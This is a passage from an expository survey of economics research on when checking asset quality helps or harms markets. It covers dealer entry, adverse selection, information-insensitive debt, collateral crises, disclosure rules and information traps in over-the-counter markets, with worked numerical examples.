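| 0 | 76 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 13.3 |

(The first row shows what the first dealer to enter would pay and earn.)

New dealers increase the profits of existing dealers, unlike new entrants in most trades, because each good business that a dealer buys makes the exchange a worse alternative for the remaining owners. The 100 businesses are worth 7,600 in total however many dealers there are, so whatever people spend on becoming dealers is wasted. Bolton and colleagues prove that when the share of good assets is fixed, too many people always become dealers, including some who could have done something more useful.

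They use this to explain why pay in brokerage and asset management kept rising while more people entered those fields. The explanation fits, although pay and employment would also rise together if customers wanted more of these services.

### When more buyers or better tests reduce the total gain

Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, shows that having more buyers, or buyers with better tests, can make a market work worse, although one would ordinarily expect either to help. A seller visits buyers one at a time in random order until one agrees to pay the lowest price the seller will accept. Buyers cannot see how many others have already refused.

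In Akkar's main example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, the item is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to buyers, and the seller will accept 20. Selling a good item creates 80 and selling a bad one wastes 20. The average gain would be 40 if buyers knew the quality, and 30 if they knew nothing, because they would then always buy. Each buyer has a test that is right 80 percent of the time. With two buyers who buy only if the item passes, a good item sells 96 percent of the time and a bad one 36 percent, so the average gain is 34.8.

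The same calculation for other numbers of buyers gives:

| Number of buyers | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 31.1 |
| 20 | 30.1 |

A second buyer helps, because a good item that fails one test by mistake may pass the other. With two buyers, nearly every good item already sells, so extra buyers mostly give bad items another chance to pass. The gain then falls back towards 30, its level when nobody has a test. Akkar proves that this eventually happens unless some test result is conclusive evidence that the item is good. If such a result exists, the gain rises towards 40 as the number of buyers grows, at least in the equilibrium where buyers are most selective.

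A better test can raise or lower the average gain, depending on which mistakes it reduces. With ten buyers, cutting the share of bad items that pass from 20 percent to 4 percent raises the average gain from 31.1 to 36.6. Suppose instead that the share of good items that pass rises from 80 percent to 96 percent, and the share of bad items that pass rises from 20 percent to 24 percent. A pass is then as convincing as before, and a fail is more convincing. A single buyer could only benefit from this test, but with ten buyers the average gain falls to 30.6.

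Akkar finds that extra information generally raises the total gain when it concerns items that a buyer would otherwise have accepted. Extra information about items she would otherwise have rejected lowers the gain, because she then buys some that others have already refused for good reason. The exception is when she should buy even knowing that everyone else had refused. Akkar notes that European Central Bank guidelines already ask lenders to be more cautious about overriding a credit score upwards than downwards. These losses depend on buyers not seeing earlier refusals, which is common in private negotiations, such as those over houses and loans.

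### Whether the information changes a real decision

Those who think checking is useful reply that it also steers money towards better projects. In the example with 100 projects, each examination saves an average of 0.2 × 70 = 14 by keeping money out of bad projects. If each examination cost 10 instead of 18, examining all 100 projects would give a total gain of 1,400, compared with 1,000 without any checking. At a cost of 15, investors would still start checking, because the first examination gains them 16, although it saves only 14. Bolton and colleagues cite Ross Levine's survey of research on finance and growth, and note that in most models of this kind there is too little finance rather than too much.

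Checking can also give producers a reason to make good assets. The last column of the table on dealers shows how much more an owner gets, on average, for a good business than for a bad one. Suppose an owner could turn a bad business into a good one by spending 10, which would add 60 to its value. With no dealers, she would get the exchange price either way, so she would not make the improvement. With 20 dealers, she would get 5 more for a good business, which is less than the improvement costs. With 40 dealers, she would get 13.3 more, so she would make it. The gap between the price of a good asset and the price of the pool therefore rewards both dealers for checking and producers for quality. Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman (2017), in *Savings Gluts and Financial Fragility*, argue that when there are a lot of savings to invest, this gap narrows and producers have less reason to make good assets.

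Bolton and colleagues find that when owners can improve their assets, a market can have too many dealers or too few. If quality is expensive to produce, good assets are scarce and dealers make large profits by finding them. These profits attract many dealers, although they do little to raise quality. If quality is cheap to produce, a few more dealers would raise it a great deal, but too few enter because most assets are already good and dealers earn little by picking them out. High profits from checking assets are therefore a poor sign that the economy needs more checking.

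Which of the two views applies depends on whether the information changes a real decision, meaning one that affects what people produce or who ends up using it. A forecast can change which seed the farmers sow if it comes before planting, but after that it changes only who keeps the harvest. The analysts in the arms race change no real decision in calm periods, because the sale goes ahead whatever they report. The buyer who tested assets when 80 percent of them were good changed no real decision either, since turning down a worthless one only left the loss with its owner. The information must also reach whoever makes the real decision in time, which the secret corn forecast never did, and the resulting improvement must be worth more than the check costs.

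Many discoveries both change decisions and redistribute wealth. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could also have profited by buying land suited to cotton before others heard about the machine. The gin greatly increased cotton production, but Whitney's profits on land would have come from the people who sold it to him too cheaply. The size of such profits is a poor guide to how useful a discovery is. Hirshleifer notes that a minor change in locomotive design might lead planners to choose a different railway route, causing large gains and losses in land values.

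## The view that markets trade more when nobody checks

Several of the losses described so far arise because one side of a trade knows, or might know, more than the other. These losses would disappear if both sides knew everything or if both knew nothing. In the lemons market with round numbers, owners kept their good items because they could recognise them. If owners were as ignorant as buyers, they would value an average item at 50, while buyers would value it at 65. Every item would then sell, producing the full average gain of 15.

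Gary Gorton and several co-authors argue that money changes hands more easily when nobody checks what backs it. A shop that accepts a bank transfer does not read the bank's loan files first, and payments would be slow and expensive if it did. On this view, people should have no reason to examine an asset they use like money.

### Why debt discourages checking

Gorton and Pennacchi (1990) argue in *Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation* that splitting up an asset's cash flows can protect people who know little about the asset from losing money to people who know more. Suppose an asset is equally likely to pay 50 or 150. A bank could buy it and issue debt with a face value of 50, leaving the bank's owners with either 0 or 100. Someone who secretly knows the outcome can profit by trading the owners' part but not the debt, which pays 50 either way. Bank deposits are an example of such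 debt, and Gorton and Pennacchi use the argument to justify deposit insurance.

Because the debt in their model carries no risk, it can never become worth checking. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, study debt that can. They measure a buyer's incentive to check by the overpayment she would expect to avoid. If the price is *p* and the claim will pay *s*, which she does not yet know, then

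value of knowing = average of max(*p* − *s*, 0).

This applies when *p* is no higher than the claim's average payoff, so that the buyer would buy without checking. A claim is information-insensitive if nobody finds it worth checking at its current price.

The table compares the debt with a half share in the same asset, each priced at its average payoff. In the last two rows, bad news has lowered the asset's worse payoff from 50 to 20.

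| Claim | Pays in the bad case | Pays in the good case | Price | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | 25 | 75 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Debt of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half share after the news | 10 | 75 | 42.5 | 16.25 |
| Debt of 50 after the news | 20 | 50 | 35 | 7.5 |

If checking costs 5, buyers check the half share both before and after the news, but they have reason to check the debt only after the news.

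Dang and colleagues prove that, among claims with the same price and average payoff, none gives buyers less reason to check than debt. When the asset does badly, a debt holder receives all of its value up to the debt's face value, while the owner of a half share receives only half. Debt therefore keeps the buyer's shortfall as small as possible.

Debt also makes the best backing for other debt. Suppose a bank has spent 50 on either the debt or the half share, before any bad news, and now wants to borrow against it. It can borrow the full 50 against the debt without giving the lender a reason to check. The half share may pay only 25, so a lender who advances *p* against it could avoid an average loss of 0.5 × (*p* − 25) by checking. That exceeds the cost of checking, 5, once *p* is above 35, so the bank can borrow only 35 against something worth 50. In practice, banks mostly back debt with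 debt. Loans back deposits, and bonds back repos, which are very short loans secured on a specific bond.

After bad news, a seller who needs cash has two options. In the example, the seller can sell debt with a face value of 40, which now pays 20 or 40. This raises 30 without giving the buyer a reason to check, because checking would save the buyer 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 on average, which is no more than checking costs. Or the seller can let the buyer check, and then raise the full 50 only in the good case, which happens half the time. Selling less is better here, but the seller still raises 5 less than the original debt is worth, so the fear of checking makes the fall in value worse.

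The effect can be much larger. In a numerical example from Dang and colleagues, multiplied here by 100, a bank needs 30 in cash and holds debt worth 100. After bad news the debt is worth 68, but the bank can raise only about 24 without giving the buyer a reason to check its value. After worse news the debt is worth 40, and the bank can raise only 4 this way. If it needs the cash urgently enough, the bank will prefer to let the buyer check and risk losing the sale. The bank's assets are always worth more than the cash it needs, so Dang and colleagues argue that requiring banks to hold more capital may not prevent this kind of crisis.

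Checking costs only 0.1 in this example. If it cost 1, the bank could raise about 13 after the worse news, and if it cost 6, the bank could raise the full 30. In the theory, it would be best if nobody could check at any price. Dang and colleagues contrast this with Robert Townsend's 1979 model of corporate lending, in which a lender pays to verify what a borrower has produced when the borrower fails to repay. In Townsend's model, it would be best if checking were free.

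### How a credit boom ends

Looking at a single sale can show how bad news prompts people to start checking, but not why the same news is harmless in one year and causes a crisis in another. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2014) attributes the difference to how long lenders have gone without checking collateral.

In their model, a firm has a project but no money. It owns a piece of land, which may have oil under it. The firm can hide what it earns but not the land, so the land serves as collateral. If the project fails, the lender takes the land. She loses her money only if the project fails and the land is also bad, so she has a reason to inspect the land first when

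(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *K* > *γ*,

where *p* is the probability that the land is good, *q* is the probability that the project succeeds, *K* is the size of the loan and *γ* is the cost of an inspection.

In Gorton and Ordoñez's numerical example, a project needs a loan of 7 and has a 60 percent chance of tripling it. An inspection costs 0.35, and 92 percent of the land is good. At the start everybody knows which land is good, so 92 percent of firms can borrow and the average loan across all firms is 6.44. In each period, every piece of land has a 10 percent chance of a change that leaves it good with probability 92 percent. People can see that a change has happened but not whether the land is now good. Inspecting such land would save a lender 0.08 × 0.4 × 7 = 0.22 on average, which is less than the inspection costs, so she lends 7 without inspecting it.

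Over time, lenders therefore know less about the land and lend more. After 50 periods, they know the quality of almost none of it, and nearly every firm borrows 7, including firms with bad land. Output also grows, because those firms' projects are as good as other firms'.

Now suppose that some of the good land turns bad and nobody can tell which. After a long boom, the effect depends on how much has turned:

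| Share of good land that turns bad | Chance that a piece of land is good | Saving from inspecting before lending 7 | What happens | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 0.22 | No inspection | 7 |
| 3% | 89% | 0.30 | No inspection | 7 |
| 8% | 85% | 0.43 | Firms borrow less to avoid inspection | 5.7 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.48 | Lenders inspect and refuse bad land | 5.8 |

The 3 percent shock has no effect. The 8 percent shock cuts lending by 19 percent even though nobody inspects, because lenders would inspect if firms tried to borrow more. After the 10 percent shock, firms do better by accepting inspection. Firms with good land still get 7, while those with bad land get nothing. Each inspection uses up 0.35.

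The same 10 percent shock does less damage early in a boom. After five periods, lenders still know the quality of about 59 percent of the land. After the shock, land they knew to be good has a 90 percent chance of still being good. Inspection is worthwhile only below 87.5 percent, so the owners of this land can still borrow 7. Average lending falls by about 7 percent, compared with 17 percent after 50 periods.

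Avoiding inspection can also slow the recovery. After the 8 percent shock, firms keep borrowing only 5.7 against suspect land until that land changes again. If lenders had inspected it, the 85 percent of firms with good land could have borrowed 7 in the next period, for an average of 5.9. Nobody pays for the inspection because most of the benefit goes to other people later.

Borrowers prefer collateral that looks good and is hard to inspect. If an inspection cost 0.70 instead of 0.35, even the 10 percent shock would have no effect. Gorton and Ordoñez built the model to explain the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and they suggest that this preference is why complicated mortgage-backed securities became popular as collateral beforehand. Buyers may also have wanted them for other reasons, such as a slightly higher return than government bonds.

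A boom can end without bad news about collateral. Gorton and Ordoñez (2020), in *Good Booms, Bad Booms*, find that crises become more likely when productivity falls a great deal during a boom. Under the inspection condition, if a project's chance of success fell from 60 percent to below 37.5 percent, a lender would have a reason to inspect land that was as good as ever, because she would end up owning it more often. In these models people start checking because the facts change, whereas in other models they can start merely because they expect others to.

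### When publishing data replaces private checking

If this view is right, disclosure can backfire, even though it is regulators' usual response to hidden risks. The news in the first example was public and accurate, but it left the asset's payoff uncertain and raised the value of private checking from 0 to 7.5.

*Opacity, liquidity and disclosure requirements* (Stenzel and Wagner, 2021) describes two opposite effects of publishing data in a 2012 model by Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, where investors differ in how well they can interpret the data. Publishing data makes a new security harder to sell, because experts can use it to pick out the better securities. But it also makes the security easier to resell, because investors might otherwise pay to find out privately what the issuer left out.

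Information in that model is all or nothing. Stenzel and Wagner let the amount of information vary and find that opaque assets can be as easy to trade as transparent ones, while assets in between are harder to trade.

In an illustrative example, an asset will pay 100 in 20 of 100 equally likely scenarios, such as a recession or a jump in the oil price. The public knows only that those 20 are on a longer list, and the longer the list, the more opaque the asset. An investor who owns the asset can pay 0.2 to find out privately that one listed scenario pays nothing. Then everybody learns which scenario has occurred, and she can sell. Half of all owners need cash and sell regardless of what they know, so buyers cannot tell whether a seller needs money or has learned that the asset is worthless.

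If the list has 25 scenarios and nobody has checked, the asset is worth 80 once a listed scenario occurs. Ruling out one scenario helps the investor if that scenario occurs, which has a 1 percent chance, and if she would otherwise have kept the asset, which has a 50 percent chance. She then sells something worthless for 80. That is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 80 = 0.4, twice the cost. If all 100 scenarios are on the list, she could sell for only 20, and ruling one out is worth 0.1. Buyers expect this and lower their offers:

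| Scenarios on the public list | Price if nobody could check | Actual price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 25 | 80 | 67 | 17% |
| 35 | 57 | 40 | 30% |
| 45 | 44 | 40 | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

Suppose a regulator makes the issuer cut the list from 50 scenarios to 35. Buyers now value the asset more highly when a listed scenario occurs, so selling them a worthless asset becomes more profitable, and 15 worthless scenarios remain to be found. The discount rises from zero to 30 percent. Cutting the list to 20 would remove the discount because there would be nothing left to discover. Publishing data therefore replaces private checking when it leaves little to find, but makes checking more rewarding when it raises the price and still leaves something to find.

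Stenzel and Wagner conclude that a single disclosure standard for all assets is a poor idea. A regulator could require more disclosure from issuers of fairly transparent assets and leave the most opaque alone, but it would need to know how opaque each asset is. They prefer subsidies for voluntary disclosure, because an issuer bears the whole cost of publishing but gets only part of the benefit. In their data on US firms, the gap between buying and selling prices is widest when analysts disagree moderately, roughly as the model predicts. They do not regard this as a full test, and analysts' disagreement is only an indirect measure of opacity.

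An experiment by Carlin and colleagues (2013), cited by Stenzel and Wagner, supports the more basic idea that people fear better-informed traders. The experimenters varied how hard it was to calculate what an asset would pay. Adverse selection became pronounced when participants knew others were better at the calculation.

### Bad assets, fraud and late losses

Critics of this view worry about what builds up while nobody is looking. *Information-Insensitive Debt and the Strange Case of Haircuts* (2011) appeared on a blog whose author called the theory flawed and warned that policy based on it would make the financial system more dangerous. (A haircut is the gap between the value of collateral and the loan against it.)

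Bad assets may accumulate when nobody checks them. In the collateral model, the share of good land returns to 92 percent whatever lenders do. But people create mortgages and bonds, and if good and bad ones support the same loan, nobody gains by making good ones. In the numerical example, the share of good collateral could fall from 92 to 88 percent before any lender had a reason to inspect it. With that margin gone, the 3 percent shock that was harmless before would cut lending by about 15 percent.

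Fraud is a harder problem, because it violates the assumption that both sides are ignorant. Suppose borrowers have let the share of good collateral fall to 80 percent while lenders still believe it is 92 percent. Inspecting would save a lender 0.56 on average, well above the cost of 0.35, but she thinks it would save only 0.22, so she does not inspect. She can judge whether inspection is worthwhile only if she already roughly knows the average quality, and somebody has to inspect a few assets to learn that.

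In a January 2012 draft of *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez consider borrowers who might know more than lenders. They defend the assumption that firms do not know the quality of their own collateral on the grounds that firms also have to pay to learn it. They leave out other hidden differences between firms, mainly because banks would screen for them and the model has no banks. Assuming that owners do not know the quality of their collateral seems reasonable for a company that has held the same land for years, but less convincing for a lender selling mortgages it made last month.

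Their answer to the charge that ignorance merely postpones losses is stronger, at least within the model. If everyone always knew the quality of all land at no cost, the 8 percent of firms with bad land would never get loans. They can borrow when nobody knows which land is bad, and this adds about 0.45 per firm to output in every period of a mature boom. When the 10 percent shock arrives, the firms that lose credit after inspection are the same ones that would have had none in an informed economy, so the only extra loss in that period is the 0.35 spent on each inspection.

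This works in the model because the quality of a firm's land is unrelated to the quality of its project, so a lender who refuses bad land turns away a good business. If firms with bad collateral also tended to have bad projects, careless lending would waste money throughout the boom, as it did in the example of 100 projects where examining each one cost only 10. The model also leaves out the bankruptcies that follow when banks have borrowed against loans that go bad.

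In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, lenders inspect less than a planner who cared about the future would. Later lenders free-ride on each inspection, because its result will probably still be true in the next period. A subsidy could give lenders the same incentive to inspect as the planner. But the planner would not always prevent crises, because the extra output during a boom can be worth the risk.

How much checking a government should want also depends on what it will do in a crisis. In the January 2012 draft, a guarantee that raises the average quality of collateral after a shock speeds up the recovery more if lenders have not yet inspected the collateral. The guarantee then lets every firm borrow more, whereas after an inspection it does nothing for firms whose land proved good. A government that plans to offer guarantees therefore has a reason to discourage checking in a crisis, the last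 thing that critics worried about hidden losses would want.

Even economists who hold this view do not recommend ignorance about everything. In *Information Dynamics and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Chousakos, Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) distinguish between learning about collateral and learning how productive each firm is. In their model, a crisis happens when people suddenly produce information about collateral, but information about individual firms' productivity during the boom can prevent the crisis or make it milder.

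## The view that learning and liquidity each change the other

Buyers may start checking assets without any bad news because they expect later buyers to check. Buyers who might resell have to consider how the next buyer will behave, so the amount of checking today depends partly on how easily assets will sell in future. Checking in turn changes which assets sell and how fast. Economists who study these links find that liquidity can encourage or discourage checking, and that a market can settle at either of two levels.

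### Trading more before the price moves

An investor who knows something about an asset earns more from it in a liquid market, because price impact, the amount an order of a given size moves the price, is smaller and she can trade more. Suppose she learns that a share is worth 10 dollars more than its price, and each 1,000 shares she orders raise the price of the whole order by 1 dollar. She earns the most, 25,000 dollars, by buying 5,000 shares at 5 dollars above the old price. If it took 2,000 shares to move the price by 1 dollar, she would buy 10,000 shares and earn 50,000 dollars. Halving the price impact therefore doubles what she would pay for the information.

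Banerjee and Breon-Drish (2020), in *Strategic trading and unobservable information acquisition*, study a trader who decides at every moment how precise a stream of signals to buy. She pays for more precision until the cost of a little more equals

*u*² ÷ 2*λ*,

where *u* is the variance of the asset's value given what she already knows, and *λ* is the price impact. She therefore studies hardest when she is very uncertain and her trades move the price little. Price impact is low when many other people are trading for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, since her orders are then hard to distinguish from theirs.

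In older models of this kind, the trader has her information from the start, and better information makes the market less liquid because dealers protect themselves. When she chooses how much to learn, liquidity and private information can rise together, so a liquid market is weak evidence that nobody in it is well informed.

The trader also reveals what she knows gradually by trading a little at a time. Banerjee and Breon-Drish find that the market learns no faster when she learns faster. The price always becomes more informative over time, but it can reflect a shrinking share of what she knows.

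Proponents of this view cite two studies that fit it. In one, institutional investors pay more attention to a company on days when its shares trade unusually heavily. In the other, people search US company filings more often after days of high turnover. News about a company could explain both patterns, because it makes people trade and read at the same time.

The result depends on the trader being able to learn gradually. Suppose instead that she must pay a fixed sum for a single signal, and nobody can see when she buys it. If the market expected her to buy it next month, she could buy it now and trade while prices still responded too little to her orders. If the market expected her to buy it now, she could wait briefly and put off the cost while losing almost no trading profit. Banerjee and Breon-Drish show that these incentives rule out a large class of equilibria, including those in which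 she chooses the date at random.

A liquid claim on an illiquid asset can be enough to reward learning. Chinese exchanges often suspend trading in individual shares, while mutual funds that own those shares keep buying and selling their own units at prices based on outdated values. Suppose a tenth of a fund is in a suspended share that it still values at 100. An investor who works out that the share is now worth 150 knows that the fund is worth 5 percent more than its stated price, and can buy units in it. Sialm and Xu (2026) report in *Trading Suspensions, Liquidity, and Information Acquisition in the Chinese Stock Market* that investors research suspended shares and put money into underpriced funds, and that when trading resumes, share prices reflect what they learned. Much of these investors' gain comes from the people who already owned the fund.

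Access to cash can have a similar effect on sellers. König and Pothier (2018), in *Safe but Fragile*, consider shadow banks, which borrow and lend much as banks do but aren't regulated as banks. Their sponsors often promise to lend them cash in an emergency, but this promise can backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shadow bank holds an asset that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and buyers offer 80. If it has to sell, it gets 80 either way, so it gains nothing by finding out what the asset is worth. If it can borrow from its sponsor instead, it can keep the asset when it is worth 100 and sell it for 80 when it is worth 60, so finding out gains it 10 on average. Buyers who suspect it of doing this will offer only 60. König and Pothier find that this suspicion can be self-fulfilling, and that the lower prices can also set off a run by the shadow bank's own investors.

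### Learning how to read the evidence

People often have public information that they do not know how to interpret, such as a credit score in a new kind of loan market. The models discussed so far leave this problem out, because a buyer or seller who pays for a signal understands it. Kurlat argues that buyers learn to interpret such information by watching how earlier assets turned out, so their expertise grows with the market's collective experience and stops growing if trade breaks down.

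In the lemons market where buyers value good items at 100 and bad ones at 30, owners of good items sell only if buyers think at least 71 percent of items are good. Suppose some items now carry a grade A label. Buyers think either the label is reliable and 90 percent of labelled items are good, or it is useless and only half are.

If buyers are 50 percent sure that the label is reliable, they expect 70 percent of labelled items to be good, and the owners of good ones withdraw them. Only bad items then sell, whether or not the label is reliable, so buyers have no track record to learn from and may stay unsure for years.

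A small difference in buyers' initial confidence determines whether this market ever develops. If buyers start out 55 percent sure that the label is reliable, they expect 72 percent of labelled items to be good, so all the labelled items sell, at about 80. If nine of the first ten turn out to be good, buyers become 98 percent sure, and the price rises to about 92.

A few bad items in a row can undo this progress. If the next three are all bad, buyers' confidence falls to 28 percent and trade in good items stops. If buyers had already seen twenty items, eighteen of them good, the same three bad items would have left them about 94 percent confident and trade would have continued. This matches Kurlat's conclusions that surprises do more damage in newer markets and that liquidity may recover slowly after a crisis. In his account, the problem in an illiquid market is too little learning, whereas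 in several of the models above the problem began when people started to learn.

### When a buyer can pass on a mistake

A buyer who can easily resell loses less on a bad asset, so she gains less from testing. In the first testing example, 20 percent of assets were bad, and testing saved the buyer 70 on each of those, or 14 on average across all assets. If she could resell a bad asset for 60 before anyone noticed it was bad, she would lose only 10 on it, and the test would be worth 2.

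Liquidity therefore makes information more valuable to someone who wants to trade on it, and less valuable to someone who only wants to avoid being stuck with a bad asset. Share traders mostly want to trade on information, while a company that buys a bond to hold its cash for a month mostly wants to avoid getting stuck.

People who accept an asset as payment usually intend to pass it on. In the simplest models of such payments, learning about an asset makes it more liquid. Suppose a shop can spend 100 a year training its staff to recognise sound promissory notes, and earns 1 from each customer who pays with one. It will train them if more than 100 customers a year carry such notes. But customers will carry them only if enough shops accept them, so the same notes might circulate everywhere or nowhere.

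Checking can also make payment harder. Lu (2023), in *Asset Liquidity, Private Information Acquisition, and Monetary Policy*, models buyers and sellers who meet in pairs and can pay to learn the quality of the asset that changes hands. Lu finds that a higher interest rate gives people more reason to check, possibly because it makes holding cash costly and so people pay with larger amounts of other assets. If an asset has a 2 percent chance of being worthless and checking costs 5, a seller who receives 200 worth of it risks an average loss of 4 and doesn't check, but a seller who receives 300 worth risks an average loss of 6 and does. Lu also finds that raising interest rates may first increase an asset's liquidity and then reduce it, or the reverse, so a central bank could not assume that small and large changes have similar effects.

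### Sellers who know and buyers who may test

*Information Acquisition and Liquidity Traps in Over-the-Counter Markets* (Zou, 2019) combines resale with cream-skimming. In an over-the-counter market, buyers and sellers deal with each other directly instead of through an exchange. The paper is also the first chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Essays On Frictional Financial Markets* (2020).

Each asset in the model is good or bad, and its owner knows which. The owner holds it until she runs into financial trouble, when she values it less and puts it up for sale. Buyers arrive one at a time. Each makes a single offer, and can first pay *k* for a test that is sometimes wrong. A buyer who gets the asset will have to sell it in the same market if she later runs into trouble.

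Suppose there are 10,000 good assets and 1,000 bad ones. If never sold, a good asset is worth 120 to an ordinary owner and 80 to an owner in trouble, while a bad asset is worth 10 and 1 respectively. People discount the future at 10 percent a year. An ordinary owner runs into trouble after ten years on average, and a seller meets an average of one buyer a year. A test costs 1 and passes 90 percent of good assets and 30 percent of bad ones.

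An owner of a good asset will not sell for less than 80, and buyers don't need to offer more, so 80 is the pooling price. A good asset is worth 100 to a new buyer, because she expects to enjoy it for some years and then sell it for 80. She gains 20 if she buys it at the pooling price.

The value of a bad asset depends on what later buyers will do. If none of them test, an owner in trouble waits a year on average and then gets 80. If they all test, only three buyers in ten make the mistake of offering 80, so she waits more than three years:

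| | If later buyers do not test | If later buyers test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a bad asset to an owner in trouble | 72.8 | 60.3 |
| Value of a bad asset to a new buyer | 41.4 | 35.1 |
| Loss from paying 80 for a bad asset | 38.6 | 44.9 |

The new buyer values the asset less than the owner in trouble does, because the buyer cannot start looking for the next buyer straight away. Everyone can see whether an owner is in trouble, so an owner who tried to sell without being in trouble would reveal that her asset was bad. In both columns, the owner of a bad asset wants more for it than a buyer who recognised it as bad would pay. She therefore turns down low offers and waits for a buyer who mistakes it for a good one.

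Suppose a buyer would pay 80 without a test. The test saves her the loss on a bad asset, *L*, in the 70 percent of cases where it catches one. But it also makes her refuse a tenth of good assets, each of which would have gained her 20. If there are *m* good assets on sale for each bad one, the test is worth

(0.7 × *L* − 0.1 × 20 × *m*) ÷ (1 + *m*).

This exceeds the cost of 1 when *m* is below (0.7*L* − 1) ÷ 3. A buyer who expects easy resale therefore tests only if fewer than 8.67 good assets are on sale per bad one. The threshold is 10.14 for a buyer who expects others to test.

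Buyers also stop testing when good assets are very scarce, because they are then unwilling to pay 80 even for an asset that has passed. A buyer stops below 0.74 good assets per bad one if she expects easy resale, and below 0.85 if she expects others to test. As with the single buyer in the first section, people pay for a test only over a middle range of beliefs, but here the range depends on what they expect others to do.

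### Why recovery is harder than collapse

When nobody tests, good and bad assets sell equally fast. About 909 good and 91 bad assets are on sale at any time, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the whole market. This ratio is above 8.67, so buyers who expect easy resale have no reason to test, and resale stays easy.

Now suppose buyers start to believe that everyone will test. The assets haven't changed, but a bad one is now harder to pass on. At ten to one, this raises the value of a test from 0.64 to 1.04. That is just above its cost of 1, so every buyer tests, as the others expected.

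Testing then changes what is on sale. In each meeting with a buyer, a good asset has a 90 percent chance of selling and a bad one has a 30 percent chance. The bad ones pile up until there are 250 on sale and 1,000 good ones, or four good assets per bad one. By then buyers have a strong reason to test whatever they expect:

| Good assets on sale per bad one | Value of a test to a buyer who expects easy resale | Value of a test to a buyer who expects others to test |
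|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 4.68 |

Pessimism was enough to start the testing, which would now continue even if every buyer became convinced that resale would be easy again. Each would still find a test worth 3.80 and pay for it, and their testing would keep the mix at four to one. Zou calls this an information trap.

With these numbers, the mix on sale falls below 8.67 to one a little over three months after testing starts, and to 6.7 to one after a year. Until it falls below 8.67 to one, a return of confidence would still end the testing, and the mix would drift back to ten to one.

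The two steady states exist together over a wide range of average quality, but a market can fall into testing through fear alone in only part of that range:

| Good assets per bad one in the whole market | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.1 to 8.67 | Buyers test even if they expect easy resale |
| 8.67 to 10.14 | Fear can start testing, and optimism cannot end it |
| 10.14 to 21.7 | Fear that others will test cannot start it, but optimism cannot end it either |
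| 21.7 to 25.3 | Optimism can end testing |
| Above 25.3 | The state in which everyone tests cannot last |

The third row may matter most in practice. Suppose a market normally has fifteen good assets per bad one, and a recession cuts this to nine for a few years. Buyers may start testing during the recession. When the market's ratio returns to fifteen, the ratio among assets on sale rises only to six, which is below 8.67, so the testing continues. A temporary fall in quality can therefore have lasting effects, even though fear alone could not have caused them. Zou built the model to explain why the market for privately issued mortgage securities stayed quiet long after house prices had recovered.

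In this example, the switch to testing slows trade less than Zou's term "market freeze" suggests. Sales fall at first from 1,000 a year to about 845, but climb back to 975 as unsold assets accumulate. Owners of good assets wait 1.1 years to sell instead of one year, and only owners of bad assets wait much longer. The switch costs about 1,760 a year, including 1,250 that buyers spend on tests. By comparison, the assets would yield 121,000 a year if nobody were ever in trouble. A test that wrongly failed more good assets would slow trade more.

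Other models of this kind of market do not produce a trap. Zou compares the paper with an earlier one by Klaus-Peter Hellwig and Shengxing Zhang (2012), which also combines resale with a choice about learning but focuses on precise tests. In that model, a change in beliefs can move the market from either steady state to the other.

Putting a perfect test into Zou's equations shows why. A buyer who identifies a bad asset for certain offers its owner 1, and the owner accepts because no later buyer will make a mistake either. Good and bad assets then both sell at the first meeting, so the mix on sale stays at ten to one whether buyers test or not. Such a test is worth 3.5 to a buyer who expects easy resale and 7.2 to one who expects others to test. If it cost 5, buyers would test only if they expected others to, and a change in expectations could switch the market in either direction. The trap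 arises only if the test is accurate enough to be worth buying but still makes enough mistakes that owners of bad assets keep waiting for a buyer who takes theirs for a good one.

In many older models, an illiquid market tends to recover on its own. Buyers offer only a low price, which owners of bad assets accept and owners of good ones refuse, so the good assets pile up. If buyers in Zou's example behaved this way, there would eventually be 110 good assets on sale for each bad one, and buyers would start offering 80 again long before that. Maurin (2015), in *Liquidity Fluctuations in Over the Counter Markets*, finds that trade can move in cycles for a related reason. A better pool of sellers makes the market more liquid, but past liquidity makes the pool worse, so prices and sales can rise and fall repeatedly without any outside shock.

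The pattern a real market follows depends on whether good or bad assets sell faster when trade is slow. If buyers test assets, good ones should sell faster, and the trap is possible. If buyers offer lower prices instead, bad assets should sell faster, and time should help.

Zou's result also depends on assumptions that do not hold in every market. One is that buyers cannot see how long an asset has been on sale or how many others have turned it down. If they could, they would avoid assets that had failed several tests, and their owners would have less reason to hold out for 80. Another is that the number of assets is fixed. A market where people keep issuing new ones might recover faster. The main model's assumption that buyers leave for good if they do not trade seems to matter less. Zou argues, without a full proof, that the trap survives when they stay and keep looking.

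### What this implies for disclosure rules and asset purchases

After the financial crisis, section 942 of the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States required issuers of asset-backed securities to publish data on the individual loans behind them. Zou assumes that investors still have to analyse the data to learn what a security is worth, and that the rule makes this analysis cheaper or more accurate.

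A cheaper test or a more accurate one can end easy trading. If the test in the example cost 0.5 instead of 1, a buyer who expected easy resale would pay for it, because it is worth 0.64 to her even with ten good assets on sale for every bad one. The state without testing would then no longer exist. The same happens if the test still costs 1 but passes 95 percent of good assets and only 20 percent of bad ones, because it is then worth 1.90 to that buyer. The mix on sale falls to 2.9 good assets per bad one, worse than with the weaker test, because the better test leaves more of the bad assets on the market.

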